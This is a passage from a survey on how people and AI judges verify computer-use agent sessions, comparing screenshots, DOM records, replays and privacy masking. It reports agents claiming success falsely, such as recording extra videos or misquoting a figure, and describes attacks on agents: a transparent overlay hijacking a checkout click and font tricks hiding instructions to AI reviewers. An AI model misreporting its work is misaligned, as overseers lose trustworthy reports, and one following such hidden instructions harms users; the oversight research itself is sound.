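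Song and colleagues also conclude that a frame from every step works better than one or two screenshots, but their evidence for this is weaker. On Ubuntu sessions that people had recorded, ExeVRM scored 84.0%, while a judge that received only the first and last screenshots scored 58.5%. However, only ExeVRM had been trained for the task. Two untrained judges that received every frame at 360 pixels scored 48.5% and 50.0%, about as well as guessing.

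In the Mac and Windows comparison, ExeVRM and the rival judges may also not have been tested on the same sessions. The published precision and recall imply that about three-quarters of the rival judges' sessions were successes, compared with half of ExeVRM's.

### When the decisive frame comes early

In a long session, a screenshot needed to judge the outcome may come well before the end. Suppose a user asks an agent to order the face wash that a magazine recommends. The last screenshots may show the right steps for buying a product, but only an earlier one shows which product the magazine recommends, so a judge that receives only the last few cannot tell whether the agent bought the right product. If it receives all the screenshots, it has to find the magazine page among perhaps a hundred images.

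*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a judge called WebJudge. It lists the task's main requirements, scores each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps the high-scoring ones. It then reaches a verdict from those screenshots and the action log.

With OpenAI's o4-mini model, WebJudge agreed with human labels on 85.7% of sessions. A judge that received only the final screenshot and the actions agreed on 79.5%, and one that received all the screenshots and the agent's final answer agreed on 78.7%. Agreement fell for both of these judges as sessions from OpenAI's Operator agent grew longer, while WebJudge's stayed fairly high even at 80 steps.

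WebJudge also had higher precision on AgentRewardBench than any judge that Lù and colleagues tested. With the same version of GPT-4o, its precision was 73.7%, compared with 69.8% for their best result, which used an accessibility tree. With o4-mini, its precision rose to 82.0%, but it became too strict. It passed 33.3% of one agent's sessions on WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites, while the experts passed 55.1%.

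*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which selects screenshots separately for each requirement. In the face wash example, an early screenshot of the magazine page might score 10 for identifying the recommended product and 0 for buying it. The verifier keeps the highest-scoring few screenshots for each requirement, so later images of the shop do not displace the magazine page.

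It also scores the session twice, with and without the screenshots, to find claims that the images contradict. In one session, an agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, although the figure on the page it had read was 2.8%.

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on 140 sessions labelled by their own experts and 106 labelled by outside reviewers. The verifier wrongly passed 1% of the failures in the first set and 8% in the second. WebJudge, running on the same GPT-5.2 model, wrongly passed 7% and 26%. The verifier also rejected about a third of the successes in each set, so its "fail" verdicts are weaker evidence than its "pass" verdicts.

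The results on the outside reviewers' sessions are more reliable because the researchers had used the other set to develop the verifier. The researchers credit the verifier's method of selecting screenshots, but it also differs from WebJudge in how it writes and scores requirements, and the test does not separate these effects.

### How VeriCUA separates evidence from claims

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, a study from Google and the University of Hong Kong, describe a judge that searches for evidence instead of reading a fixed set of inputs. Given only a recording, it works as follows:

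1. It looks over the recording and turns the user's instruction into a list of requirements, marking each as mandatory or optional.
2. It chooses what to inspect. It can search the action log, enlarge part of a frame or search an accessibility tree.
3. It makes up to three separate passes. In each, it looks for evidence that the requirements were met and then for evidence that they were not.
4. It marks a requirement as met only if every completed pass found suitable support. It marks one as unmet only if separate checks found evidence against it. Anything else is unknown.
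5. It passes the session if every mandatory requirement was met and fails it if any was unmet. Otherwise the session is unsettled.

The rules distinguish attested evidence, which comes from observing the state of the computer, from asserted evidence, which shows only what the agent intended or claimed. Suppose the user asked the agent to save a note:

| Evidence that the agent saved the note | Type |
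|---|---|
| A click on "Save" in the action log | Asserted |
| The agent's message that it saved the note | Asserted |
| A screenshot from just before the click | Asserted |
| A later screenshot with the note in the list of saved notes | Attested |
| A recorded accessibility tree that lists the saved note | Attested |
| The stored file, if the judge can read it | Attested |

VeriCUA can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but that evidence cannot by itself establish that a requirement was met. This rule addresses judges' tendency to believe the agent. In one phone session, the agent gave a convincing answer about the nearest park, but a map from 18 steps before the end showed a closer one. VeriCUA found the map, while two of the three other judges passed the session.

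Attested evidence can still mislead reviewers. For example, a screenshot of one of the false "Saved" messages in the study by Yin and colleagues would mislead them even if it were attested. Reviewers who use VeriCUA's labels also still need a procedure for handling records that conflict.

### What accessibility trees added on WebArena

Sun and colleagues ran VeriCUA with different inputs on 715 recorded WebArena sessions. "Settled" is the share of sessions in which VeriCUA's search produced a verdict.

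| Input | Settled | Unsettled | Accuracy, all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 33% | 67% | 80.0% |
| Screenshots and trees | 75% | 25% | 80.0% |
| Trees | 85% | 15% | 76.7% |

When VeriCUA's search doesn't settle a session, the accuracy figures count a fallback verdict instead. The same model reaches this verdict before the search, in one attempt, from the last five frames and the agent's reasoning and actions. VeriCUA hides it during the search. With screenshots alone, two-thirds of the verdicts were fallbacks, which are made without a rule against relying on the agent's claims.

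Overall accuracy can therefore be equal even when accuracy within the two groups differs. If 90% of the verdicts settled from screenshots were correct, about 75% of the fallback verdicts would have to be correct to give 80.0% overall. With trees added, 82% accuracy for settled verdicts and 74% for fallback verdicts would give the same total. The published table does not report accuracy for each group.

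The trees clearly helped VeriCUA reach more verdicts whose evidence a reviewer can check, but the test doesn't show that they made its verdicts more accurate. The accuracy of three simpler judges also changed little, by 0.2 to 1.9 points, when Sun and colleagues took away the screenshots and left the judges with trees, and one of the three improved.

VeriCUA reads shortened trees, with names cut to 110 characters and at most 150 lines per read, so full trees might give different results. Another table in the same paper lists the WebArena score for screenshots and trees together as 82.7% instead of 80.0%. This unexplained difference makes the 3.3-point deficit for trees alone less certain.

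Another weakness is that the reference labels came from WebArena's automatic checkers. In the sessions that Lù and colleagues collected, these checkers passed 30.8% of one agent's WebArena attempts, while experts passed 55.1%. Some of VeriCUA's apparent errors may therefore be the checkers' mistakes.

### Reading stored files and databases

VeriCUA improved much more when it could read an application's stored data. Sun and colleagues tested this on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, by saving the phone's state after each session and letting the judge inspect it. One version of VeriCUA could examine only the interface, while the other could also read files, databases and settings.

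| Measure | Interface only | With stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions settled | 45% | 82% |
| Accuracy, all sessions | 77.0% | 90.5% |
| Accuracy, settled sessions | 87.9% | 95.1% |
| Failed sessions wrongly passed | 3 of 41 | 3 of 41 |

This test had no fallback for cases where VeriCUA declined to give a verdict, and the researchers counted each one as a "fail". Overall accuracy rose because VeriCUA recognised more successes. Based on the published rates, it passed 19 of 33 successful sessions when it could examine only the interface, and 29 when it could also read the stored data. Every additional correct verdict relied on a file or an application's own data.

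In one session, a user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three and claimed success. Two judges accepted this claim, but another judge, VeriCUA, found the extra clips in the phone's media storage.

The test is small, but it gives the clearest evidence in these studies that an additional source can improve accuracy. Many reviewers lack access to the kind of source it used. A company can check its own application's database but usually can't read an outside shop's order system. The closest substitute is often to have the agent reopen the order page before the session ends.

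### Why a second record hurt in one study and helped in another

In AgentRewardBench, a judge with a screenshot and an accessibility tree had lower precision than one with only the screenshot. In VeriCUA's WebArena test, adding trees to screenshots more than doubled the share of settled sessions but left overall accuracy unchanged. These results are compatible, partly because precision and the share of settled sessions are different measures.

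The judges also used the records differently. GPT-4o mini received both at once and had to give a verdict in one response, so it could easily miss the one relevant line in a long tree. VeriCUA could search a tree for a particular value and then check a frame, which makes a second record less distracting. It also used a newer model and could consult trees from throughout the session, not only the last one.

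The source of the labels may also affect judges' scores. The AgentRewardBench experts worked mainly from screenshots. If an accessibility tree revealed a failure that they had overlooked, a judge that correctly reported it would be marked wrong.

This explanation is plausible but untested. A direct test would give the same model the same sessions and records, and vary only whether it received all the records at once or could search them. Until then, the safest conclusion is that a second record helps most when the judge can consult it to answer a specific question. Shi and colleagues similarly tell their judge to look elsewhere if a tree is truncated.

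### Do people judge better from video or DOM replay?

Results from model judges don't establish which records help human reviewers judge correctly. A model may receive an accessibility tree as thousands of lines of text, while a person using DOM replay sees a rebuilt page. A person watching a video can notice movement, but most of these judges received separate still images. People also get tired and skip steps, so a record that helps a model could easily be too long for a human reviewer.

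The available studies suggest that people often miss errors whatever record they use. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of Magentic-UI, which displays an agent's actions and explanations beside a live browser and saved screenshots. In the first study, ten of twelve completed attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the log listed three items added to a food order, and the participant believed it although the browser showed only two.

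The second study compared three summaries of finished sessions, each linked to screenshots. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Several people accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. This suggests that a record organised around the agent's steps can lead reviewers to trust the agent too much, although the tasks differed between the summaries.

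Participants in the third study used an interface built around requirements and assumptions. They found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Rosset and colleagues found a similar tendency to pass failed sessions. Their outside reviewers judged each session, read the Universal Verifier's reasoning and could then revise their verdicts. They changed 34 verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure. One reviewer had accepted a list of services at a UPS location because they sounded likely, although no screenshot showed them. Reviewers may have made some of these changes out of deference to the verifier, but the UPS case shows how a reviewer can fill a gap in the record without noticing.

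*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a 2026 paper on agents' summaries of their own work, cites interviews with 17 developers who described oversight as mostly spot-checking. It also cites a comparison of ways to supervise computer-use agents, in which the choice of method affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them.

None of these studies compares reviewers using video with reviewers using DOM replay, and there appears to be no published comparison for computer-use agents. Research on software bug reports or usability testing may contain a closer match. A useful experiment would randomly assign reviewers to video, DOM replay or both for the same sessions, then measure their accuracy, speed and confidence. It should include sessions in which the decisive evidence appears in only one record, because an average over easy sessions could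 hide a difference.

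## Which record should be believed when pixels and page structure disagree?

A screenshot and a DOM snapshot from the same session can both be accurate and still disagree, because the screenshot shows what the browser displayed and the snapshot describes the page's structure. Which one a reviewer should rely on depends on the question they are trying to answer.

| Question | Best record | What it leaves open |
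|---|---|---|
| What was on the screen? | A screenshot or video frame from that moment | What the controls did |
| What received the click? | The target of the browser's click event | What the agent meant to click |
| What did the agent perceive? | The stored input of the model call | Which part of the input the model relied on |
| What finally changed? | The server's data or the saved file | Who or what changed it |

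Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, tested an attack in which no screenshot could show what the agent clicked. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 took a screenshot of a checkout page and planned to click "Place Order". One second after the screenshot, a script activated a transparent layer over the whole page without changing any pixels. In all 45 runs, the layer received the click and sent the form to the attacker's address, while the agent reported clicking "Place Order". The click event's recorded target would be the layer, and a network log would contain a request to "/attack" instead of "/submit".

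In another of Xu's attacks, a separate desktop window appeared over the button and received the click. The page's DOM and click events would not record that window, but a recording of the whole display would show it.

### What the agent perceived

Many agents receive a screenshot and page structure together. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, measured which one models follow when the two conflict. They searched 38 live websites and, without editing any page, collected 225 elements whose text in the DOM differed from the text on the screen. Four open models read the screen correctly about 95% of the time when given only the screenshot.

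Some of the mismatches arose because the software had captured the DOM just before a clock, counter or ticker changed. When the models had both the screenshot and the old DOM, they gave the outdated value in 38% to 88% of these cases, depending on the model. When the mismatch came from a descriptive label, they followed the page structure at most 8% of the time.

The out-of-date group had only 42 elements from 11 sites, and the open models were small, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. But GPT-5.4 also followed the DOM text 55% of the time on pages where the researchers had altered it. People who had both records followed the conflicting structure in only 3% of cases. A reviewer could therefore see the right price in a stored screenshot and not realise that the agent had used an old price from the tree. If the agent's next message contains a value that appears only in the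 tree, that is good evidence that it used the tree.

The stored input also has to be the version the model received. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a 16-pixel checkbox on a 3840×2160 display, which shrinks to about 5 pixels wide when software reduces the image to 1280×720. A reviewer who opens the original image may see a tick that the model could not make out.

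According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the company's service shrinks an ordinary 1920×1080 image to 1456×819 for some models, unless the developer asks for an error instead. The service rejects oversized screenshots from the current computer-use and browser-use tools, so the application must shrink them first and can save the result.

Old screenshots also drop out of the input. Anthropic suggests limiting the input's length by keeping the latest three screenshots and periodically replacing 25 older ones with the words "[Image omitted]". By its 30th screenshot, an agent may no longer have the one that showed the terms of a sale, although the image is still in the session's folder. The record should therefore contain the full input of every model call, or at least a list of the images in each. Developers may have to turn this on, because the event that stores a model's input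 and output is optional in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, part of an open standard for monitoring software.

### Six causes of disagreement

| Cause | Telltale sign |
|---|---|
| The records come from different moments | A slightly earlier or later frame matches the structure |
| The element is covered or off-screen | Its position is under another element or outside the viewport |
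| The content was drawn outside the DOM | The pixels show text or controls that have no entry in the DOM |
| A font or style alters the text | The text is in the same place in both records but reads differently |
| The replay is faulty | The screenshots match the recorded events, and only the rebuilt page differs |
| The site gives people and machines different content | The agent's records agree with each other, but an ordinary browser receives another page |

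The first explanation to check is that the two records were captured at different times, because the gaps are long. Xu measured an average of 6.51 seconds between the agent's screenshot and its action across ten desktop tasks. Jiang and colleagues show that the Forbes home page loads an advertisement over the article shortly after the page appears. A DOM snapshot taken before the advertisement loads and a video frame taken afterward would disagree, but both would be accurate.

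*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent that reads page structure may choose a button below the visible area without scrolling. The video then shows the agent acting on something that never appeared. Structure can also contain entries that match nothing on the screen. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people checked Android screens and found that 10.6% of the entries had no valid visual counterpart and that 37.4% of screens had at least one such entry.

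Browsers draw some menus and dialogs outside the DOM. To include a dialog in screenshots, the software behind *ScaleCUA* dismisses the browser's own dialog and puts a copy, with buttons that do nothing, into the page. The pixels and the DOM then agree, but both show a dialog that the browser has already closed. Anyone who uses this method should log each substitution.

A font can make the screen and the DOM differ because it contains a table that links each character code to a shape. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (2025) explains how an attacker can edit this table so that one character looks like another. If a font draws "9" with the shape of "1", the DOM contains "£900" while the screen shows "£100". *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes test papers that used this method to make instructions for AI models look like harmless text, such as a copyright notice. Displaying the DOM's text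 in a standard font reveals the original characters.

Replay faults can come from missing behaviour as well as missing files. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026) warns that a saved page may not reproduce the live service's login, network requests, timers or changes of state. A saved page can therefore show a "Loading" message indefinitely if the server reply that would have replaced it never arrives.

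Sites can also send different pages depending on the visitor's browser name, network address or ability to run scripts, according to *A Whole New World* (2025). Within one browser, this normally doesn't make the pixels conflict with the DOM, because both come from the same response. The conflict appears when a separate tool downloads the HTML, or when a reviewer visits the site to check. A different page on the second visit is weak evidence that the site treats visitors differently, because the site may have changed between visits. A better test is to make several visits at the same time, some automated and some not. Even then, a difference need not be malicious. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) cites research showing that common automation software changes what websites serve.

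### A procedure for reviewers

1. Check the clocks. Correct for any offset between machines, then find the nearest screenshots and snapshots on either side of the disagreement. If the page changed between them, both records may be right.
2. Identify the agent's input channel. The stored model call shows whether the agent had the image, the structure or both. This settles what the agent could have known, which may differ from what was true.
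3. Test whether the fault arises only in replay. Read the raw recorded events, then open the replay with network access blocked so that it can't load newer files. If the raw events match the screenshot, suspect the player or a missing file.
4. Look for the effect. A submitted choice or a saved change should leave traces in later frames, in the data the browser sent or in the server's reply.
5. If nothing decides the point, leave it unresolved, as VeriCUA does with a requirement it marks as unknown.

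If it is unclear which record is right, both should stay attached to the disputed point, because later evidence may support the one that now seems less convincing. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026), a proposal for sharing evidence about agents between organisations, marks contradictory events as gaps and lets someone add a counter-record that identifies the disputed entry.

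### A ticked box that looks empty

Suppose an agent has to open a shop account without signing up for marketing emails. The form has a standard checkbox labelled "Send me offers". The records in this example are invented, and times are in seconds.

| Time | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | Screenshot the model received | The box is ticked |
| 14.20 | Click event | The target is the checkbox |
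| 14.50 | Video frame | The box is empty |
| 14.52 | Saved HTML | `<input type="checkbox" name="offers" checked>` |
| 18.30 | Request to "/signup" | A name and an email address, but no "offers" field |

The frame and the HTML are only 0.02 seconds apart, with no click between them, so timing is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The agent clicked because the model's input showed a ticked box that it needed to clear.

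The "checked" attribute in the saved HTML gives a checkbox's default state, according to MDN's *HTMLInputElement*, part of a reference site for web developers. A click changes the current state, which the browser stores separately, and leaves the attribute unchanged. A replay rebuilt from that HTML alone would therefore show a box that started out ticked as still ticked, even if the agent had cleared it.

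The request settles the disagreement by showing that the agent had cleared the "offers" checkbox. Browsers leave unticked checkboxes out of the data a form submits, and the request has no "offers" field.

Now suppose the request had contained "offers=on" although the video still showed an empty box. A script might have ticked the box again without the browser redrawing it, in which case the video would match the screen but the user would still get the emails. *The :checked pseudoselector for slotted content fails to repaint* (Tutto, 2022) reports a fault of this kind in WebKit, the engine behind Safari, affecting checkboxes that take their styles from a shadow tree. Another developer found that the box looked the same after a script changed its state, and a WebKit engineer noted that hovering over the label made the browser redraw it. A tick that appears later without a new click or script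 change is therefore a sign of this fault.

A custom checkbox is harder to judge because, as MDN's *ARIA* notes, it needs extra code to submit a value with the form. The tick on screen, the ARIA attribute and the submitted value can disagree. If the recorder didn't store the submitted data, the reviewer can report that the screen showed an empty box but should leave open whether the user was subscribed.

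### "Saved" without a successful request

In the second invented case, an agent changes a customer's delivery address.

| Time | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 20.00 | Click event | The target is "Save" |
| 20.03 | Network log | A request to store the address begins |
| 20.08 | Video frame | "Saved" appears |
| 50.03 | Network log | The request times out without a reply |
| 51.00 | Agent's message | "I updated the delivery address." |

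"Saved" appeared almost 30 seconds before the request ended, so the page did not wait for the server. Some developers design pages this way to make them feel faster. The video accurately shows what was on the screen, and the agent's message is a reasonable reading of it. The agent may have had no way to learn of the failure. In Anthropic's browser tool, for example, the command for reading network activity is off by default.

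The address may have changed despite the timeout, because the server could have stored the new one and its reply could have been lost. A reply refusing permission would be much stronger evidence that the change had failed. The reviewer should also look for a later retry, since some pages keep unsent changes and try again.

Suppose the agent reloads the page at 70 seconds and the response contains the old address. This is good evidence that the change had not been saved by then, unless the response came from the browser's cache. Without a reload or access to the shop's database, the reviewer can say only that the page displayed "Saved" and that no request succeeded. The stored address remains unknown.

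### Who controlled the recorder?

A recorder that runs as a script inside the page is exposed to the page's other scripts. Hantke and colleagues describe recorders that replace browser functions with versions that log each call. A page can avoid the log by keeping a copy of the original function and calling that instead, as some advertising libraries do. These recorders also can't log access to certain read-only properties, such as the page's address. Hantke and colleagues' modified version of Chromium avoids both problems.

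Click records are harder to protect, because the best record of a click's target usually comes from a script. Operators can reduce the risk by running that script in a separate environment, where the page can't replace the recorder's functions. Chromium provides such environments for outside software. On a suspicious site, the reviewer should also check that the requests after a click match its recorded target.

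The agent's own account deserves less trust, because the agent can misread the page or assume an action worked. Even a result such as "Clicked element ref_3" in Anthropic's browser tool is only the application's acknowledgment of a command. An agent that can run code might overwrite a log stored on the same machine, even by accident, so the recorder should send its files to storage the agent can't change.

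The same principle applies to a model that judges the session. In VeriCUA, by Sun and colleagues, the surrounding software rather than the judge attaches the source and timing to each piece of evidence. It also rejects any finding that cites a check the judge never ran.

A digital signature can show that nobody altered a log entry after its producer signed it, but not that the entry was correct. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* makes the broader point that packaged evidence still depends on what its producer asserted.

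Two records from one source, such as an action log and a mouse pointer drawn from that log, count as only one confirmation. A recording made outside the agent's virtual machine and a record from the server provide a much more independent check.

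## What does session replay of human website visitors teach about reviewing agents?

Most DOM recorders began as tools for studying how people use websites. The companies that sell them have good methods for finding the few sessions worth watching among thousands, and those methods largely work for agents too. The recorders themselves are less suitable for agents because their recordings can have gaps that could leave an agent's purchase unexplained.

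### From server traffic to DOM replay

Early session replay recorded traffic at the server. *Systems and methods for recording and visually recreating sessions* (Wenig, Tsyganskiy and Landry, 2001) describes a filter that copies each request from a visitor's browser and each response from the server, so that an analyst can step through the screens the visitor saw. The patent was filed in 1998 and assigned to the software company SAP. The inventors wanted to learn how buyers moved through online shops and what happened just before an error. In 1999, two of them helped found a company based on the idea.

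Server traffic doesn't show where a visitor moved the mouse, or what they typed and deleted before submitting a form. Later tools recorded this activity inside the page. *ClickTale* (Oz, 2006), a mailing-list post about one such service, describes "movies" that include every mouse movement, click and keystroke. According to CMSWire, site owners set up the service by adding JavaScript to each page.

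These movies were reconstructed from the DOM, not recorded from the screen. A script in an ordinary web page can read the DOM without a browser prompt, but it can't record the screen unless the visitor agrees to one, and few shoppers would.

DOM changes also take little bandwidth. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, expects its recorder to send less than 100 kB a minute. A modest video stream of 500 kilobits a second would send 3,750 kB in the same time.

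Mouseflow, another replay company, adds in *How Session Replays Work* that video is hard to search, slow to analyse and likely to capture confidential information. The last point is weaker than the others, because a DOM recording can contain the same information unless the recorder masks it. DOM recordings are easier to search, however. Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, says in its guide *Session Replay for Web* that an analyst can also click any element in a replay to inspect its HTML.

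Site owners who use session replay accept an approximate record. Sentry tells customers that its replays are not pixel-perfect and may differ from what the visitor saw.

### How analysts choose what to watch

PostHog's *Finding the replay you need* calls scrolling through the list of recordings "the worst place to start". Analysts do better to start with a number or an error and use it to find a recording. One common starting point is a funnel, a chart of how many visitors reach each step of a process.

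Suppose 1,000 people reach a shop's payment page and 620 of them pay. An analyst narrows the other 380 to the 90 whose sessions contain an error. If 70 of those 90 used the same browser, watching three or four of their recordings may be enough to discover that a pop-up covers the "Pay" button in that browser.

Sentry suggests other starting points, including a sudden rise in errors, a complaint from a particular user and clicks that don't work. A "dead click" is a click on something that looks interactive but does nothing. "Rage clicks" are repeated clicks on the same element by someone getting no response. The cause may be a script error, a slow response or an invisible layer over the button.

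PostHog lets the analyst jump to the moment of an error and read the console messages and network requests from that time. Sentry's guide recommends looking for a failed request just before the error, or a second click before the first request finished.

Datadog and Sentry both offer AI summaries with links to moments in the replay. Datadog also divides the timeline into labelled chapters, such as "Review cart and checkout".

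### Does replay speed up diagnosis?

No independent study appears to have tested whether commercial DOM replay helps people find faults faster. The closest studies had mixed results, and they tested tools that record how a web page's code ran, which gives developers more information than a DOM replay does.

*Interactive Record/Replay for Web Application Debugging* (Burg, Bailey and colleagues, 2013) introduces Timelapse, a tool that saves the user's input, network responses, clock times and random numbers, then reruns the page's code with the same values. Twelve developers each attempted one task with Safari's standard debugging tools and another with those tools plus Timelapse. Timelapse made no significant difference to their speed or success.

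One reason is that developers typically spent 10% to 15% of their time reproducing the fault, so in a 40-minute task even an instant replay could save only four to six minutes. Timelapse also made reproducing a fault so easy that developers seemed more willing to do it repeatedly. Developers who worked methodically used the tool well, but it distracted the less skilled ones.

In *How Omniscient Debuggers Impact Debugging Behavior*, Wang and LaToza (2025) tested Replay, a commercial tool that lets developers step backwards through a recorded run. Twenty participants each tried to fix one fault with Replay and another with Chrome's developer tools. They fixed 9 of 20 faults with Replay and 11 of 20 with Chrome, which is not a significant difference. Replay reduced the median number of reruns of the program from ten to two.

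All the participants were new to Replay, so experienced users might do better. But some of the difficulty came from the tool's design. One button took participants from a recorded click to the code that first responded to it, but the fault was in code that ran later. Most of those who started with this button failed to get from there to the function they needed. For one fault, Replay had not recorded the important click, which was on "Open" in the operating system's file window.

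Wang and LaToza contrast this with Whyline, a research tool that lets developers ask why a program produced a given output. An earlier study found that Whyline made developers faster and more successful. This suggests that reviewers of agents may gain more from links between outcomes and their causes than from better rewind controls. For example, a reviewer who sees a wrong delivery address could follow a link to the action that entered it.

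Two studies of phone apps suggest that a list of steps makes a video more useful. In *GIFdroid* (2021), developers trying to reproduce ten bugs from screen recordings took an average of 65.0 seconds per bug with a generated trace of the actions and 171.4 seconds without one. In *Read It, Don't Watch It* (2023), which had eight participants, written descriptions of each step cut the average time from 5.53 minutes to 3.46. Participants could match each description to an action in the video, so they were less likely to lose their place.

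The researchers tested their own tools and measured how quickly people could repeat what they saw, not how well they judged it. The results still support keeping an action log with a video. The software in both studies had to work out the steps from the pixels, whereas an agent's software already has the commands.

### Finding the agent sessions worth reviewing

People replay only about 8% of the sessions recorded at Browserbase, so companies that run agents also need to choose what to watch. Searching by event works at least as well for agent sessions as for those of human visitors. A reviewer can list every click on "Pay", every rejected form or every session in which the agent visited an unfamiliar site.

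Comparing sessions can also help reviewers find the cause of an error. Sentry tells analysts to check whether everyone who met an error had the same software release, browser or path through the site. Reviewers of agent sessions can similarly compare model versions, instructions and websites. If an agent began choosing the wrong delivery date on the day its developer changed models, a reviewer would first suspect the new model, but the site may also have changed that day.

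Some of the filters need new settings for agents. A rage-click detector that looks for several clicks within a few seconds will miss an agent that tries the same dead button once every ten seconds. Counting repeated actions on the same target, whatever the time between them, should work better. Datadog writes AI summaries only for sessions that have at least four actions and last at least 45 seconds, so it would not summarize a session in which an agent only opens a product page and clicks "Buy now", even though those two actions can spend money.

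Filters also find only the problems that someone thought to look for. The false "Saved" messages in the experiment by Yin and colleagues would produce no errors or repeated clicks, so reviewers should also watch a random sample of sessions. If 2% of an agent's sessions fail silently, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one such failure, although the reviewer still has to notice it.

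Datadog keeps a list of who has watched each replay. With the same list for agent sessions, a company could check whether anyone had watched the replay of a disputed purchase before approving it.

### When a missing session matters

Analysts of human visitors usually want to learn about a website, which they can do from some of its visits, whereas someone reviewing an agent often wants to know about one particular session.

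Suppose a shop records a random 10% of visits, and a fault affects 200 visitors. The shop can expect about 20 recordings of the fault, and the chance of having none is less than one in a billion. If agent sessions are recorded at the same rate and an agent makes one disputed purchase, there is a 90% chance that the purchase was not recorded. It is therefore reasonable to watch only a sample of agent sessions, but a bad idea to record only a sample of purchases.

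PostHog's *Control which sessions to record* describes rules that start a recording only when a session meets certain conditions, and Sentry can start one when an error occurs. Recordings that start this way may miss an agent's earlier mistakes. If an agent chose the wrong product ten minutes before its card was declined, a recording that starts when the card is declined won't show that choice.

Recordings can also end early. Sentry stops recording after 15 minutes without a click or a move to another page, even if the user is scrolling or typing. An agent that spends 20 minutes scrolling through a long contract could therefore sign it after the recording has stopped. Sentry also limits each replay to 60 minutes, so a six-hour session would lose its last five hours.

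Other gaps come from faults. Sentry's *Understanding Sessions for Browser JavaScript* lists reasons a recording may stop by itself, including a failed upload, a full buffer and too many changes to the page. For visitor analytics, it makes sense to lose the recording and keep the site running, but if an agent has a company credit card, it may be better to pause the agent until the recorder works again. The log should at least contain the time and reason for each stop.

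A replay that only approximates the page causes a similar problem. An analyst can still see that visitors overlook the delivery charge if the replay uses the wrong font, but a price shown in the wrong place could lead a reviewer to blame the agent for buying the wrong ticket.

### Pages that the operator does not control

The usual fixes for an incomplete replay require control of the website. Datadog's *Session Replay Troubleshooting* tells site owners to change their servers' settings to let the replay load fonts and images, to add an attribute that lets the recorder read certain stylesheets, and to install the recorder separately inside embedded frames. A company whose agent shops at someone else's site can't do any of this, but it controls the browser, which gives it other options.

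| Problem | What a site owner can do | What an agent's operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| The replay can't load a font or image | Allow the replay's address to load it | Save the file during the session |
| The recorder can't read a stylesheet | Change the page and the server to permit it | Save the file during the session |
| An embedded frame is missing | Install a recorder in the frame | Insert a recorder through CDP, or use video |
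| The server failed for an unknown reason | Link the replay to the server's error log | Save the server's reply and reopen the order page |

The last problem is the hardest for an operator to solve. Sentry can place server errors on the same timeline as the replay, but only if the site's developers have installed its software on both the page and the server. An operator can set this up for agents that work in the company's own applications. On an outside shop's site, the browser receives only what the server returns, which may be no more than "Something went wrong".

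A shop that uses session replay may also have recorded the agent as if it were an ordinary visitor. That recording would be useful in a dispute because neither the agent nor its operator controlled the recorder. However, the operator can't count on it, because the shop may have left the session out of its sample, masked the text or deleted the file.

### What the agent's own log adds

Website visitors don't explain their actions. Someone who abandons a full basket may have objected to the delivery charge or gone to answer the door. Datadog's AI summaries include the visitor's intent, but the software infers it from the visitor's actions.

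A reviewer can compare an agent's order with its instruction, such as "Buy a two-metre cable for less than £10". A program can do some of this checking, such as flagging any order above the price limit. If the agent bought a one-metre cable, its stated reasons may show whether it misread the page or decided that the shorter cable would do. A recording of its clicks alone would look the same in both cases.

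Analytics companies' reasons for choosing DOM replay over video are also weaker for agents. An agent's operator can record the browser from outside, and a cloud browser doesn't have to send the video over a shopper's connection. The operator can also search the action log for "Pay" and open the video at that time.

An operator who already has an action log has more reason to keep the DOM for details that don't appear on screen, such as hidden fields, than for search.

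## How does privacy masking limit what a recording can show?

A record detailed enough to explain an agent's mistake can also contain passwords, card numbers and other people's personal data. Recorders reduce this risk by masking, or replacing or hiding sensitive text and images. In an agent's session, however, the hidden value may be what a reviewer needs to check.

### Masking a DOM recording

A DOM recorder usually masks a page before any data leave the browser. It can do this in three ways:

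- It replaces what someone typed into a field. Sentry does this for every input field by default.
- It replaces text that the page displays. In an example from Datadog's *Session Replay Privacy Options*, a basket total of $50.00 becomes a dollar sign and asterisks.
- It blocks a whole element. Datadog puts a grey block in the recording instead.

Developers use selectors to choose which elements to mask. Selectors are patterns that match an element's type, class or attributes. According to Mixpanel, a masking rule also applies to the elements inside the one it matches.

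When masking rules list individual fields, the recorder stores the text of any field they miss. Suppose a shop renames the class of its card field from "card-number" to "payment-field". A rule that masks "card-number" no longer matches, so the recorder stores customers' card numbers until someone notices. PostHog calls masking fields one at a time "a dangerous game of whack-a-mole" and advises developers to mask all text first, then reveal the parts they know are safe. Dynatrace's *Configure masking* (2026) recommends the same approach for most applications, because new elements then stay masked.

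This advice matters even more for agents. A site owner can write masking selectors for its own pages, but an agent's operator can't write them for a site the agent has never visited. The operator therefore has to mask nearly everything or accept some leaks.

Some masks keep the format of the text. Dynatrace replaces digits with zeros and all other characters except punctuation with asterisks. If an agent enters "14.03.2027", the replay could show "00.00.0000". A reviewer can see that the agent entered a date in the right format, but not whether it was the right date.

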